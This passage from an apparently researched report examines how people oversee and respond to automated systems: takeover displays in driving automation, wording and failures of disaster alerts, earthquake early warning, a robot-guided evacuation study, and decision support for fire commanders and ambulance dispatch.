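- both the boxes and the line

Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Every driver faced six silent failures on an urban route. Three involved visible hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved hidden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. When the car failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. No alarm sounded. Drivers had practised with one silent failure beforehand.

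The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% before the car would have collided. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. By this measure, about 85% of takeovers succeeded, but some of these drivers might still have crashed. On average, they acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Even with hard braking, a car traveling at 50 km/h needs about as much road to stop as it covers in 0.9 seconds at that speed.

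After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they felt.

| Comparison | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: boxes v no display | +0.61 points | Yes |
| Awareness: boxes v boxes and path | +0.45 points | Yes |
| Trust: path v no display | +15.5 points | Yes |
| Trust: boxes and path v no display | +20.8 points | Yes |
| Takeover success: type of display | – | No |
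| Takeover success: night v day | Odds about 15 times lower | Yes |
| Takeover success: visible v hidden hazard | Odds about 9 times higher | Yes |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 (range 2.3 to 7), and trust ratings averaged 46 (range 0 to 91). The boxes raised awareness by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the two displays with a path raised trust by a similar amount. Adding the path to the boxes lowered awareness, perhaps because it cluttered the view.

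Darkness and hidden hazards mattered far more to the outcome. The odds of taking over in time were 15 times lower at night, which would reduce a 95% chance by day to about 56%. A hidden hazard would reduce a 95% chance to about 67%. Drivers also acted 1.06 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones and 0.59 seconds later at night than by day. Each extra point of awareness went with acting 0.16 seconds earlier, so the 0.61 points associated with the boxes would correspond to a difference of only about 0.1 seconds.

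Wang, He and colleagues also describe a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trust the car less in the dark and become more aware. Their results contradict the claim about awareness, because awareness ratings were 0.25 points lower at night. Drivers tensed their muscles in preparation more often at night, which fits greater vigilance, but they took over less successfully.

### Whether awareness explains the benefit

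Wang, He and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers mainly by raising situation awareness. They tested this with path analysis, which splits a display's effect on takeover success into two parts. The indirect part is the display's effect on awareness multiplied by awareness's effect on success. For the boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or 0.43 on the model's scale. The direct part is the display's effect on success when awareness stays the same. The total effect is the sum of the two parts, which they did not report but which can be calculated from their figures.

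| Display compared with none | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Boxes and path | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant and none of the direct effects was, which the researchers interpret to mean that awareness accounts for almost all of the benefit. For the planned path, though, the direct effect cancels the indirect one, so there is no overall benefit. The direct effects are also very uncertain. For the boxes, the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.70, so even the total effect of 0.44 might be zero.

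The missing main effect in the earlier table also does not settle whether the type of display affects takeover success, because the researchers tested display type in a model that already included awareness. If a display worked entirely by raising awareness, holding awareness constant would hide its effect. The simplest useful figure would be the unadjusted share of successful takeovers with each display.

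A more serious problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over. Drivers who had just caught a failure had more reason to rate themselves as aware than those who had just missed a pedestrian. Success could therefore have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Drivers who are good at spotting hazards would also score well on both awareness and takeovers, whichever display they had. Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

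Self-rated awareness can also be wrong. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes research by George Nasser and co-workers in which drivers' perceptions did not match their performance. Brain recordings might have provided a more objective measure, but in the display experiment they were only weakly related to self-rated awareness. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had less alpha-band activity at the back of the head, which other research links to visual attention. Models in which awareness linked the displays to brain or muscle activity fitted the data poorly.

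The two analyses also give different results for the planned path. In the regression, only the boxes raised awareness significantly above the level with no display, while in the path analysis all three displays did. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that detection boxes make drivers feel more aware, but it does not establish that this feeling leads to better takeovers or that the planned path helps. According to Wang, He and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Jung and co-workers found better responses to silent failures when the planned path appeared on the windscreen, so whether the path helps remains an open question.

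### Steering together with the car

Another approach is to keep the driver steering so that she can feel what the car is about to do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes against it, then gives way completely and resumes after she lets go.

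The 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated run, the car failed to detect one motorcycle and steered towards it, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The drivers knew the system might behave unsafely, and each experienced eight such failures.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less force, and their minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The gain in reaction time may be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they timed the reaction to the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and with traded control, to the moment when the automation gave way. The minimum time to collision does not have this problem, and its improvement was smaller but still significant.

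In the test-track experiments, by contrast, having hands on the wheel made no difference. Those drivers only had to hold a wheel that the car was turning, whereas drivers with shared control had to keep correcting the steering, and a push towards the motorcycle gave them direct evidence of the car's plan. The drivers in Delft were also expecting trouble, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

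The drivers' feelings were again a poor guide to safety. George and colleagues expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control. A late, large correction may feel more like taking charge than an early, small one. Drivers also disliked strong forces that opposed what they meant to do, so a shared system that pushes hard enough to inform them may also annoy them.

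### Displays that raise trust more than performance

Showing the planned path creates a design problem because it is meant to expose the car's mistake in a silent failure, yet it made drivers trust the car more. Drivers rated their trust right after failures, and the car failed equally often in every group, so its performance did not justify the higher trust.

The effect could be stronger on the road. A driver might see thousands of sensible green lines before she sees one that runs through a pedestrian. Each correct line gives her a reason to trust the car, so she may have stopped checking by the time a wrong one appears. In the test-track experiments, every driver who crashed had trusted the car to cope. Wang, He and colleagues did not show that higher trust made their drivers intervene less, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

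Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver without a display catches 70% of silent failures. With the display, she trusts the car more and catches only 60% unaided. The display must then reveal a quarter of the remaining 40% just to bring her back to 70%. If it reveals half of them, she catches 80%. A designer therefore has to measure the change in interventions, because ratings for trust or awareness can rise whether drivers catch more failures or fewer.

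Displays also reveal some failures better than others. A missing box helps a driver who sees a stationary car ahead and assumes that her own car has detected it, the mistake that Victor and colleagues describe. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, however, the driver cannot notice that the box is missing. A planned path has the same limit, because a line across an apparently empty road looks normal. These displays should therefore help more with visible hazards, but Wang, He and colleagues did not test this.

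Missing boxes are also hard to notice because the driver has to compare the road with the display, object by object. Woods and Sarter wanted abnormal conditions to stand out at a glance, and a line that runs through an obstacle comes closer to doing that. If the car detects an object but still plans to drive through it, the box misleads the driver and only the line shows the error.

A car could warn the driver of a possible error, for example when its camera and radar disagree about whether something is ahead. The designer would have to choose an alarm threshold and accept some false alarms, and the driver would still get no warning if both sensors missed the object.

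Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver must actively share control. Most of their drivers had received classroom training on what the car could not do, but it was not enough.

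## Public warnings in disasters

A resident who receives an evacuation alert usually has far more time to act than a driver who receives a takeover request. She also has more to find out, because she often cannot see the hazard and may never have received such an alert before. People therefore spend much of the time after a public warning checking whether it is true and applies to them.

### From receiving a warning to acting

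In 1990, the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen described the steps between receiving a warning and acting on it, and researchers still use their model. Suppose a resident's phone displays an evacuation warning for a wildfire. She has to understand that a "warning" means getting ready, while an "order" means leaving. She also has to believe that the fire is real, see that it threatens her street and decide what to do. Along the way she usually looks for confirmation, for example by calling a neighbour, searching online or checking outside for smoke.

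Researchers use the term "milling" for this searching and confirming. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) says milling causes the delay between an alert and people's response, and finds that it happens regardless of the hazard, technology or sender. Better design can therefore shorten milling but probably not eliminate it.

Confirming an alert can use up time people need to evacuate. In an invented example, a fire will reach a family's street in 60 minutes, and the family needs 20 minutes to pack and 25 to drive to safety, which leaves 15 minutes to confirm the alert. If confirming it takes 5 minutes, they reach safety with 10 minutes to spare, but if it takes 20, they are still on the road when the fire arrives.

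It is often sensible for residents to confirm an alert, since some alerts are wrong. But they also have to search when an alert leaves out something they need to know, such as which streets are in danger. A clearer alert can save them that part of the search.

### What a warning should contain

Researchers building on Mileti and Sorensen's work have settled on five kinds of content for public warnings. The descriptions below are based on slides that Jeannette Sutton, who studies warning messages, presented to EENA (2025), the European association for emergency numbers.

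| Content | What the message should give | What people must otherwise find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A local, familiar and trusted sender | Whether the alert is genuine |
| Hazard | The threat and what it could do to people | What is happening and how bad it is |
| Place | Familiar landmarks and known boundaries | Whether they are in danger |
| Time | When the hazard will arrive and when to start acting | Whether they can wait |
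| Action | What to do to stay safe | What to do |

Fitting all five into a phone alert is difficult because American emergency alerts allow either 90 or 360 characters. Sutton and Kuligowski (2019) point out in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* that engineers designed these systems around technical requirements and largely overlooked what people in danger need to know. Sutton and Kuligowski used existing research to write templates for phone alerts and Twitter.

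According to the National Academies, START, an American research centre that tested phone alerts, found that an alert should give the time left until the hazard arrives. Alerts usually gave the time when the message expired. A resident who reads "in effect until 6 p.m." may think she has until 6 p.m. to leave, when the fire could arrive at 4.

Research on tornadoes puts the best warning lead time at between 15 minutes and just over 30, because people who get much more than that are less likely to take shelter promptly. Some researchers expect a similar decline when drivers get a very long time budget, although drivers have seconds, rather than minutes, in which to be distracted.

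Officials also need time to write a message. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) contains ready-made statements about each hazard's effects and the appropriate actions, so an official under pressure only has to add the sender, the place and a link or phone number.

### Rewriting a wildfire alert

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an alert about the Kenneth Fire, one of several wildfires burning that week. FOX Weather's *City-wide emergency alert in Los Angeles sent in error to millions* (2025) quotes part of its text: "An EVACUATION WARNING has been issued in your area." The county meant the alert for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills, according to the Coordinated Joint Information Center's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), but it went to nearly 10 million people.

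The message would have been poor even if it had reached only the right people. It named the county fire department but did not mention a fire. It gave no place except "your area" and no time. Its advice to watch for "any threats" gave people nothing specific to look for, though it did tell them to be ready to leave and to gather family, pets and supplies. A better version might read:

> LA County Fire Dept, Jan 9, 3:56 PM: The Kenneth wildfire could reach homes in West Hills, Calabasas and Agoura Hills within 2 hours. If you are there, pack now and be ready to leave. If you need extra time, leave now. If you are anywhere else, this alert is not for you.

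The two-hour estimate is invented, and officials may not have a reliable one. The new text has about 270 characters, which leaves room for a link to a map. The last sentence matters most if the alert reaches people outside the danger area, because it lets someone 40 miles away dismiss the alert at once. That sentence does not say that people elsewhere are safe, because other fires were burning.

A 90-character version has to leave much of this out:

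> LA Co Fire: wildfire near Calabasas, Agoura Hills, West Hills. Be ready to leave.

This version keeps the source, hazard, place and action but omits the time of arrival and the advice for people who need longer. Visitors may not know the place names in either version. American mobile providers had until December 2026 to add maps that show recipients where they are relative to the emergency.

### Alerts that went too far or came too late

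A software fault sent the Kenneth Fire alert to the whole county. Staff had selected the right area, but the system failed to upload its outline to the national alert network, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). Genasys, which makes the software, suspected a network disruption. Nothing on the screen warned the sender. Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

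Genasys then added a prompt that appears when an alert is about to go county-wide, as Los Angeles County (2025) explained in a letter to Congress. The county also added the date and time to its message templates so that people can recognise old alerts, which some phones had kept receiving after the county cancelled them.

Other alerts that week came too late or never came. The California State Auditor published an inquiry into the Palisades and Eaton fires, which killed 31 people, on 1 December 2026. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) summarises what it found about phone alerts for evacuation orders:

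| | Palisades Fire | Eaton Fire |
|---|---|---|
| No phone alert | 3 zones | 1 zone |
| Alert only when the fire was within half a mile or had arrived | 5 zones | 9 groups of zones |
| Deaths | 7 in these eight zones | All 19, in the nine groups |

The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts caused any of these deaths. The fire moved fastest in some of the same places, which could explain both the late alerts and the deaths. Still, a fire moving at 2 miles an hour covers half a mile in 15 minutes, which is less time than the family in the earlier example needs to pack.

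Much of the delay came before the alerts were sent, so faster delivery to phones would not have prevented it. Firefighters suggested evacuating western Altadena just before midnight on 7 January, but the alerts went out hours later, according to a county review that PBS SoCal describes. In Los Angeles County, a field commander normally radios a request to a dispatcher, who contacts the emergency office that writes and sends the message. High winds had also grounded the aircraft that would have shown where the fire was going.

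Most of those who died were over 50 or had potential disabilities, and the auditors recommended more targeted help for people who have trouble evacuating. Such people may need a longer time budget than their neighbours, as some drivers do.

### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake alerts leave no time for officials to write a message or for residents to call a neighbour. Software has to decide whom to warn, and the first few seconds of data allow only a rough estimate of an earthquake's magnitude. Waiting for a better estimate reduces false alarms but shortens the warning. The table shows the effect of waiting another 4 seconds if damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres a second.

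| Distance from the source | Damaging waves arrive | Warning if the alert arrives at 8 s | Warning if it arrives at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 km | 8 s | None | None |
| 42 km | 12 s | 4 s | None |
| 70 km | 20 s | 12 s | 8 s |
| 140 km | 40 s | 32 s | 28 s |

People nearest the source, where the shaking is usually strongest, lose their warning entirely. The radius of the area without warning grows from 28 to 42 kilometres, making the area 2.25 times as large.

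A system can send an early alert and update it instead of choosing a single moment to warn people. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts does this, using the motion sensors in ordinary phones. When a phone lying still detects an earthquake's first, faster waves, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). The server compares signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its magnitude. It sends a "Be Aware" notification where it predicts weak shaking and a "Take Action" alert where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and plays a loud sound, even if the phone is on "do not disturb".

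The grades help only if the magnitude estimate rises fast enough. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people with Google affiliations, examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off the Turkish coast in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.3 seconds and first estimated its magnitude at 4.8. The estimate had risen to 5.8 after 12.7 seconds and reached its final value of 6.0 after 17.1. By then, waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres a second would have covered 60 kilometres, well past Çorlu, 43 kilometres from the epicentre, where instruments recorded the strongest shaking.

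Only 117,000 of the roughly 8 million people who experienced moderate or stronger shaking were in areas that got a "Take Action" alert, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had begun. Most of the others had already received the quieter notification. The paper's headline figure, that 90% of people in the shaken area could have had a correct and timely alert, refers to that notification. The earthquake struck at lunchtime, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the notification would not have woken most people at night.

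A much worse underestimate came in February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. The system first estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to The Decoder. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although 10 million people could have received one, some of them with 35 seconds of warning. Stogaitis writes that the median error in the system's first magnitude estimate has since halved, from 0.50 to 0.25. But that median covers many earthquakes, and very large ones are the rarest and the hardest to estimate quickly.

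### An earthquake that did not happen

ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, relies on seismometers. On 4 December 2025, it sent phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. In preliminary findings, the US Geological Survey traced the error to five stations (*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, 2026). Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up city noise.

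Requiring several stations to agree is a good safeguard only if they fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. Five independent stations would all be wrong together once in 10¹⁵ moments. If one fault, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, can affect three of them at once, all five would be wrong once in a billion moments, a million times as often. ShakeAlert's software checked for bad signals but did not catch this combination.

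A system official told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert caused by something in the field. In earlier errors, the earthquakes were real but the alerts reached too many people.

### What people do when the alert sounds

In many countries, the recommended response to an earthquake alert is to drop to the ground, take cover under something sturdy and hold on. After the 2025 earthquake in Türkiye, Google asked people who had received an alert what they did, and 67,056 replied.

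| Response to the alert | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Dropped, took cover and held on | 20.9% |
| Shared the alert with others | 25.4% |
| Waited, looked for information or similar | 36.0% |
| Did nothing | 17.7% |

Mousavi and colleagues combine the first two rows into an "active response" of 46%, but only about one response in five was the recommended protective action. Sharing an alert does not protect the person who stops to do it, though it may protect someone else.

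The survey is also a weak basis for estimating what everyone did, because people chose whether to answer and those who had done the right thing may have been more willing to reply. Only half of the respondents said the alert came before the shaking, so some of the others may have taken cover because they felt the ground move.

The timing of the alert appears to have had a modest effect on people's responses. The published counts imply that roughly 14% of people alerted before the shaking did nothing, compared with about 21% of those alerted after it. Mousavi and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.074, which indicates a small effect. They also give active-response figures of 53% for people alerted before the shaking and 27% for those alerted during it. These figures are probably each group's share of all active responses, not its response rate, because the groups made up 50.5% and 26.9% of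 the respondents.

Elsewhere, people have been more likely to stop and look. Mousavi and colleagues compare their results with three earlier studies:

- In Japan, Nakayachi and co-workers studied alerts for two earthquakes in 2018. As many as 54% of people did nothing (the paper prints "infections", evidently a slip for "inaction"), and those alerted by phone tended to look for information first.
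- In California, Goltz and co-workers studied ShakeAlert warnings of a magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Ojai in 2023 and also found more inaction than in Türkiye. People alerted before the shaking were no more likely to act than those alerted during it.
- In New Zealand, Vinnell and co-workers found that people mostly stopped and waited or looked for more information after Google's alerts for two earthquakes in 2021. Few took protective action.

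Android phones also deliver ShakeAlert's warnings, and Google's survey of American users gave slightly different results. Only 15.1% did nothing, a smaller share than after the Turkish earthquake, and the most common response was to wait or look for information. Among the countries compared, American users reported the smallest gain in trust, even though they were the most likely to get their alerts before the shaking.

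These differences between countries are hard to interpret because the earthquakes differed too. Many of the alerts were for weak shaking, when stopping to look is a reasonable response. In Türkiye, people who felt strong shaking were much more likely to act, and the 2023 disaster was still recent. Stogaitis reports that in Google's worldwide survey, which drew more than 1.5 million responses, taking cover was the most common response to a "Take Action" alert. But only 36% of respondents got their alert before the shaking, according to Physics World.

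Some people act quickly but don't follow the recommended advice. After two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, videos showed people looking at their phones and then rushing outside, according to Harvard's earth sciences department (Harvard EPS, 2026). Running outside gets people away from a building that may collapse, but it exposes them to falls and falling debris if the shaking starts before they are clear. In the 2025 earthquake, at least 359 people were injured in Istanbul, mostly through panic rather than building damage. Nobody has established whether the alerts increased or reduced these injuries.

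False alerts can lead people to ignore later ones. They seem to reduce trust in these systems somewhat, but not to turn many people against them. In Google's worldwide survey, 79% of people who got an alert and felt nothing still found it very helpful. In the survey in Türkiye, people who felt nothing after an alert were more likely than others to say they would trust the next one less. Neither survey tracked how people responded to the next alert.

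### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. The text ended "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The recording included the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill", according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The officer said he heard "This is not a drill" but missed the word "exercise".

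The interface did little to stop him. Live and test alerts were in the same drop-down menu, and after he chose one, the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", according to preliminary findings by the FCC, the American communications regulator. The prompt did not show whether the alert was live or how many people would receive it.

Clearer menus and prompts would help an officer who meant to run a test but clicked the wrong line. They would presumably not have stopped the officer in this case, who by his own account believed the threat was real and meant to send a live alert. The prompt that Genasys added in Los Angeles addresses a different problem by warning a sender when an alert she meant for three communities is about to go to the whole county.

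When an officer wrongly believes a threat is real, someone else needs to check before an alert goes out. The agency had not required a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. It later required two officers to validate every alert and test (MPR News, 2018). The second check takes a little time, but there is probably enough time for it before a missile alert has to go out. ShakeAlert's warnings have to go out too quickly for even one person to check them, so its software has to catch its own errors.

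Correcting the false alert took far longer than sending it. Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency had no procedure for recalling a false alert and wrote a correction template only afterwards. Los Angeles County sent its correction in about half the time, though to people who had only been told to get ready to leave.

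The wording also made the alert hard to dismiss. It included a hazard, a place and an action, though no sender or time of arrival. Many people would first have wondered whether it was a drill, and the alert stated, "This is not a drill." Such a sentence shortens milling, which is useful when the alert is true, but it also discourages the checking that might expose a false one.

### Following a robot out of a building

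In a burning building, a robot could lead people out instead of sending them a message. In 2016, Paul Robinette and co-workers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow one. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used.

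All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In small follow-up tests with other kinds of failure, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had come in through.

The result is striking, but the sample is small. Even if 11% of people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 26 participants followed it. For the 13 who had seen it fail, a refusal rate of 21% would give the same 5% chance. The experiment also took place in a university building with a robot that the experimenters had provided, and some participants may have assumed that neither the building nor the robot would put them in real danger. People may also follow a robot that stands in smoke and points because they have no other guidance, even if they don't trust it much.

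The same group's earlier experiments had led them to expect something different. In computer-simulated evacuations, a single mistake by the robot greatly reduced people's trust. An apology or a promise to do better could restore that trust, but only if it came when the robot next asked the person to follow, not straight after the mistake. People may judge a robot more calmly on a screen than in a smoky corridor. The difference could also come from the kind of mistake, since a wandering route to a meeting room is only weak evidence that the robot can't find the exits.

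Later work has not settled how much a robot's performance affects people's trust in it. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites some studies in which trust rose and fell with the robot's performance, and others in which people quickly came to trust automated systems too much. It also describes how people in emergencies tend to form groups and follow one another calmly. Robinette's participants had no such group around them when the alarm sounded. In an occupied building, a few people who knew the way out might draw others away from a faulty robot, or a few who followed the robot might lead the rest the wrong way.

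## Decision support for dispatchers and emergency crews

Dispatchers, paramedics and fire commanders make urgent decisions as part of their job, whereas most people who receive a public warning have had little practice in responding to one. Experience often lets these professionals decide without comparing options, so a tool that requires them to compare options may slow them down.

### How experienced commanders decide

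For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers examined 156 decisions, 78% of which took less than a minute. In 127 cases, the commander recognised the situation as familiar and knew what to do. Commanders weighed options against one another in only 18 cases, although the researchers had expected them to compare two options at a time. In the other 11, commanders had to work out a new approach.

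The researchers summarised this in the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a familiar type of fire. The match reminds the commander of what to aim for, what to expect next and what people usually do. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action and looks for flaws. If the commander finds a flaw, they change the action or consider another.

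One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a sign. He considered the standard rescue harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. He then rejected a rescue strap, failed to think of another way to use the strap, and settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. This took less than a minute. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he should have used a rope.

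In another case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the cues did not fit the kind of fire he expected.

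These accounts rely on memory, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives a commander could have considered. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, collected more direct evidence by fitting head cameras to 23 British commanders at 33 real incidents. In 27 of the incidents, the commander first assessed the situation and then acted, with no sign of planning in between. The pattern was similar whether or not time was short.

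The recordings support the idea that commanders act on recognition, but they provide less support for the idea that commanders imagine an action and check it. Commanders rarely showed signs of anticipating what would happen next. A quick mental check might not be visible on video, although the researchers also asked commanders to explain their thinking as they watched the footage.

Neither study assessed whether the decisions were good. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (2015) contrasts Klein's generally favourable view of expert intuition with a more sceptical research tradition and questions whether a human is the best decision-maker at a fire.

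### Showing cues and checking plans

Klein and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that people under time pressure would either ignore tools that list options or make worse decisions with them, while tools that improve situation awareness would help. If they are right, a display should show the few cues that would confirm or contradict the commander's view of the situation.

In a fire at a plastics factory, the commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A thermal camera could help a commander make the same judgement by showing that the temperature was still rising a minute after spraying began. A list of five ways to attack the fire would not show that the crew was spraying the wrong place.

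A tool could also prompt commanders to check their first idea. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) describes a later model in which people question and verify their intuitions when a situation is unusual. FireRescue1 reports on training in "Decision Controls", a rapid mental checklist that Cohen-Hatton helped to study. Once commanders have an action in mind, they consider its goal, its likely consequences and whether the benefit justifies the risk. Brief training markedly changed how they made decisions, though the decisions were not necessarily better.

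*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) presents RADAR, prototype software that helps check a plan but leaves the planning to the commander. It works backwards from the goal to find "landmarks", conditions that every successful plan must meet. If a large fire requires large engines and too few are free, RADAR alerts the commander, who can request more before continuing.

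All seven people in a preliminary survey found the alerts relevant. Four wanted an alert to block the plan, while three wanted only a warning. Blocking is risky if the software's information is incomplete. For example, the software might reject a workable plan because it has no record of a water tanker that a farmer has just offered.

### From detection to dispatch

Several steps come before recommending an ambulance. Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (2022) built a set of tools for road accidents in Tennessee, which they describe in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*.

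The first step is to detect the accident. Their software combines reports from drivers using the navigation app Waze with traffic, weather and accident records. Responding to every report would waste ambulances, so the researchers balanced detection accuracy against how precisely the software identified each accident's place and time. In tests with data from Nashville, it detected more than 40% of incidents earlier than traditional reporting did.

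The second step is to forecast where accidents will happen, which is difficult because accidents are rare. When the researchers divided Tennessee's interstate highways into segments and four-hour periods, more than 99% of the combinations had no accident. They grouped similar segments and rebalanced the data so that a model had enough accidents to learn from. Some models with worse scores on standard statistical measures reduced simulated response times more than the models with the best scores. An emergency service should therefore test a forecast by its effect on response times.

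The third step is to decide where ambulances should wait. With only 20 ambulances and 30 waiting places, there are about 7 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements. To make the problem manageable, the software divides the city into regions, assigns ambulances to each, and then plans within each region. In the Nashville tests, this gave shorter average response times than planning for the whole city at once.

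The last step is to choose an ambulance for each call. Pettet and colleagues kept the usual rule of sending the nearest free one, because emergency agencies had told them that legal constraints limit the choice and that the seriousness of an incident is very hard to judge from a call.

*Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes how dispatchers use scripted questions to sort calls into 30 to 40 types of complaint, each with 4 to 17 subtypes. But callers may panic or misunderstand what they see, and the categories can be crude. One crew member in *From 911 to Hospital* said that "injury major" could mean a hurt toe or an amputation, and that some patients reported to have abdominal pain had turned out to be in cardiac arrest.

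### When a farther ambulance is better

Sending the nearest ambulance is simple, but it can leave the next caller with a long wait. Suppose the nearest ambulance would arrive in 4 minutes and leave the next caller waiting 10, while a farther one would arrive in 6 minutes and leave the next caller waiting 5. If p is the chance of a second call while the first ambulance is busy, the expected total wait is 4 + 10p minutes with the nearest ambulance and 6 + 5p with the farther one.

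| Chance of a second call | Nearest ambulance | Farther ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 min | 7 min |
| 40% | 8 min | 8 min |
| 60% | 10 min | 9 min |

The farther ambulance is better only if the chance of a second call is above 40%. If calls arrive at random and the first ambulance is busy for an hour, a 40% chance means the area averages slightly more than one call every two hours.

This calculation gives a minute of waiting the same weight for both patients. If a minute matters twice as much to the first patient as to the next, the chance of a second call must exceed 80% to justify sending a more distant ambulance. If it matters more than two and a half times as much, sending the nearest ambulance is better even if a second call is certain. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest should therefore send the nearest suitable ambulance. For a sprained ankle, where a minute might matter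 half as much as it does for the next patient, the threshold falls to 20%.

The best choice also depends on how the service measures success. If its target is to reach every patient within 8 minutes, sending the farther ambulance meets the target for both callers, while sending the nearest one misses it whenever there is a second call. By this measure, sending the farther ambulance is better however unlikely a second call is, even though it usually makes the average wait longer.

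In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) simulated an alternative to the nearest-ambulance rule and found the same conflict. Their alternative reduced the share of late arrivals by 18% but increased the average response time by 37%. They do not claim that it is better in practice. Researchers have known since 1972 that the nearest-ambulance rule is not always the best, as Jagtenberg (2016) points out in another article. The rule is still common, according to *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025).

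One compromise is to keep the rule for the most urgent calls and protect coverage on the rest. Guigues and colleagues describe a method by Andersson and Värbrand that gives each zone a preparedness score:

preparedness = (1 / demand) × Σ (weight of ambulance / its travel time to the zone)

Closer ambulances get larger weights. Suppose a zone has a demand of 2 and two free ambulances, one 5 minutes away with a weight of 1 and the other 10 minutes away with a weight of 0.5. Its preparedness is ½ × (1/5 + 0.5/10) = 0.125. After one ambulance is dispatched, the other becomes the closest and gets a weight of 1. Sending the closer one lowers the score to 0.05, while sending the farther one lowers it only to 0.10. For a less urgent call, the method picks from the ambulances that can arrive within a set time, choosing the one that leaves the worst-covered zone with the highest score. Guigues and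 colleagues propose a new preparedness measure for the same purpose.

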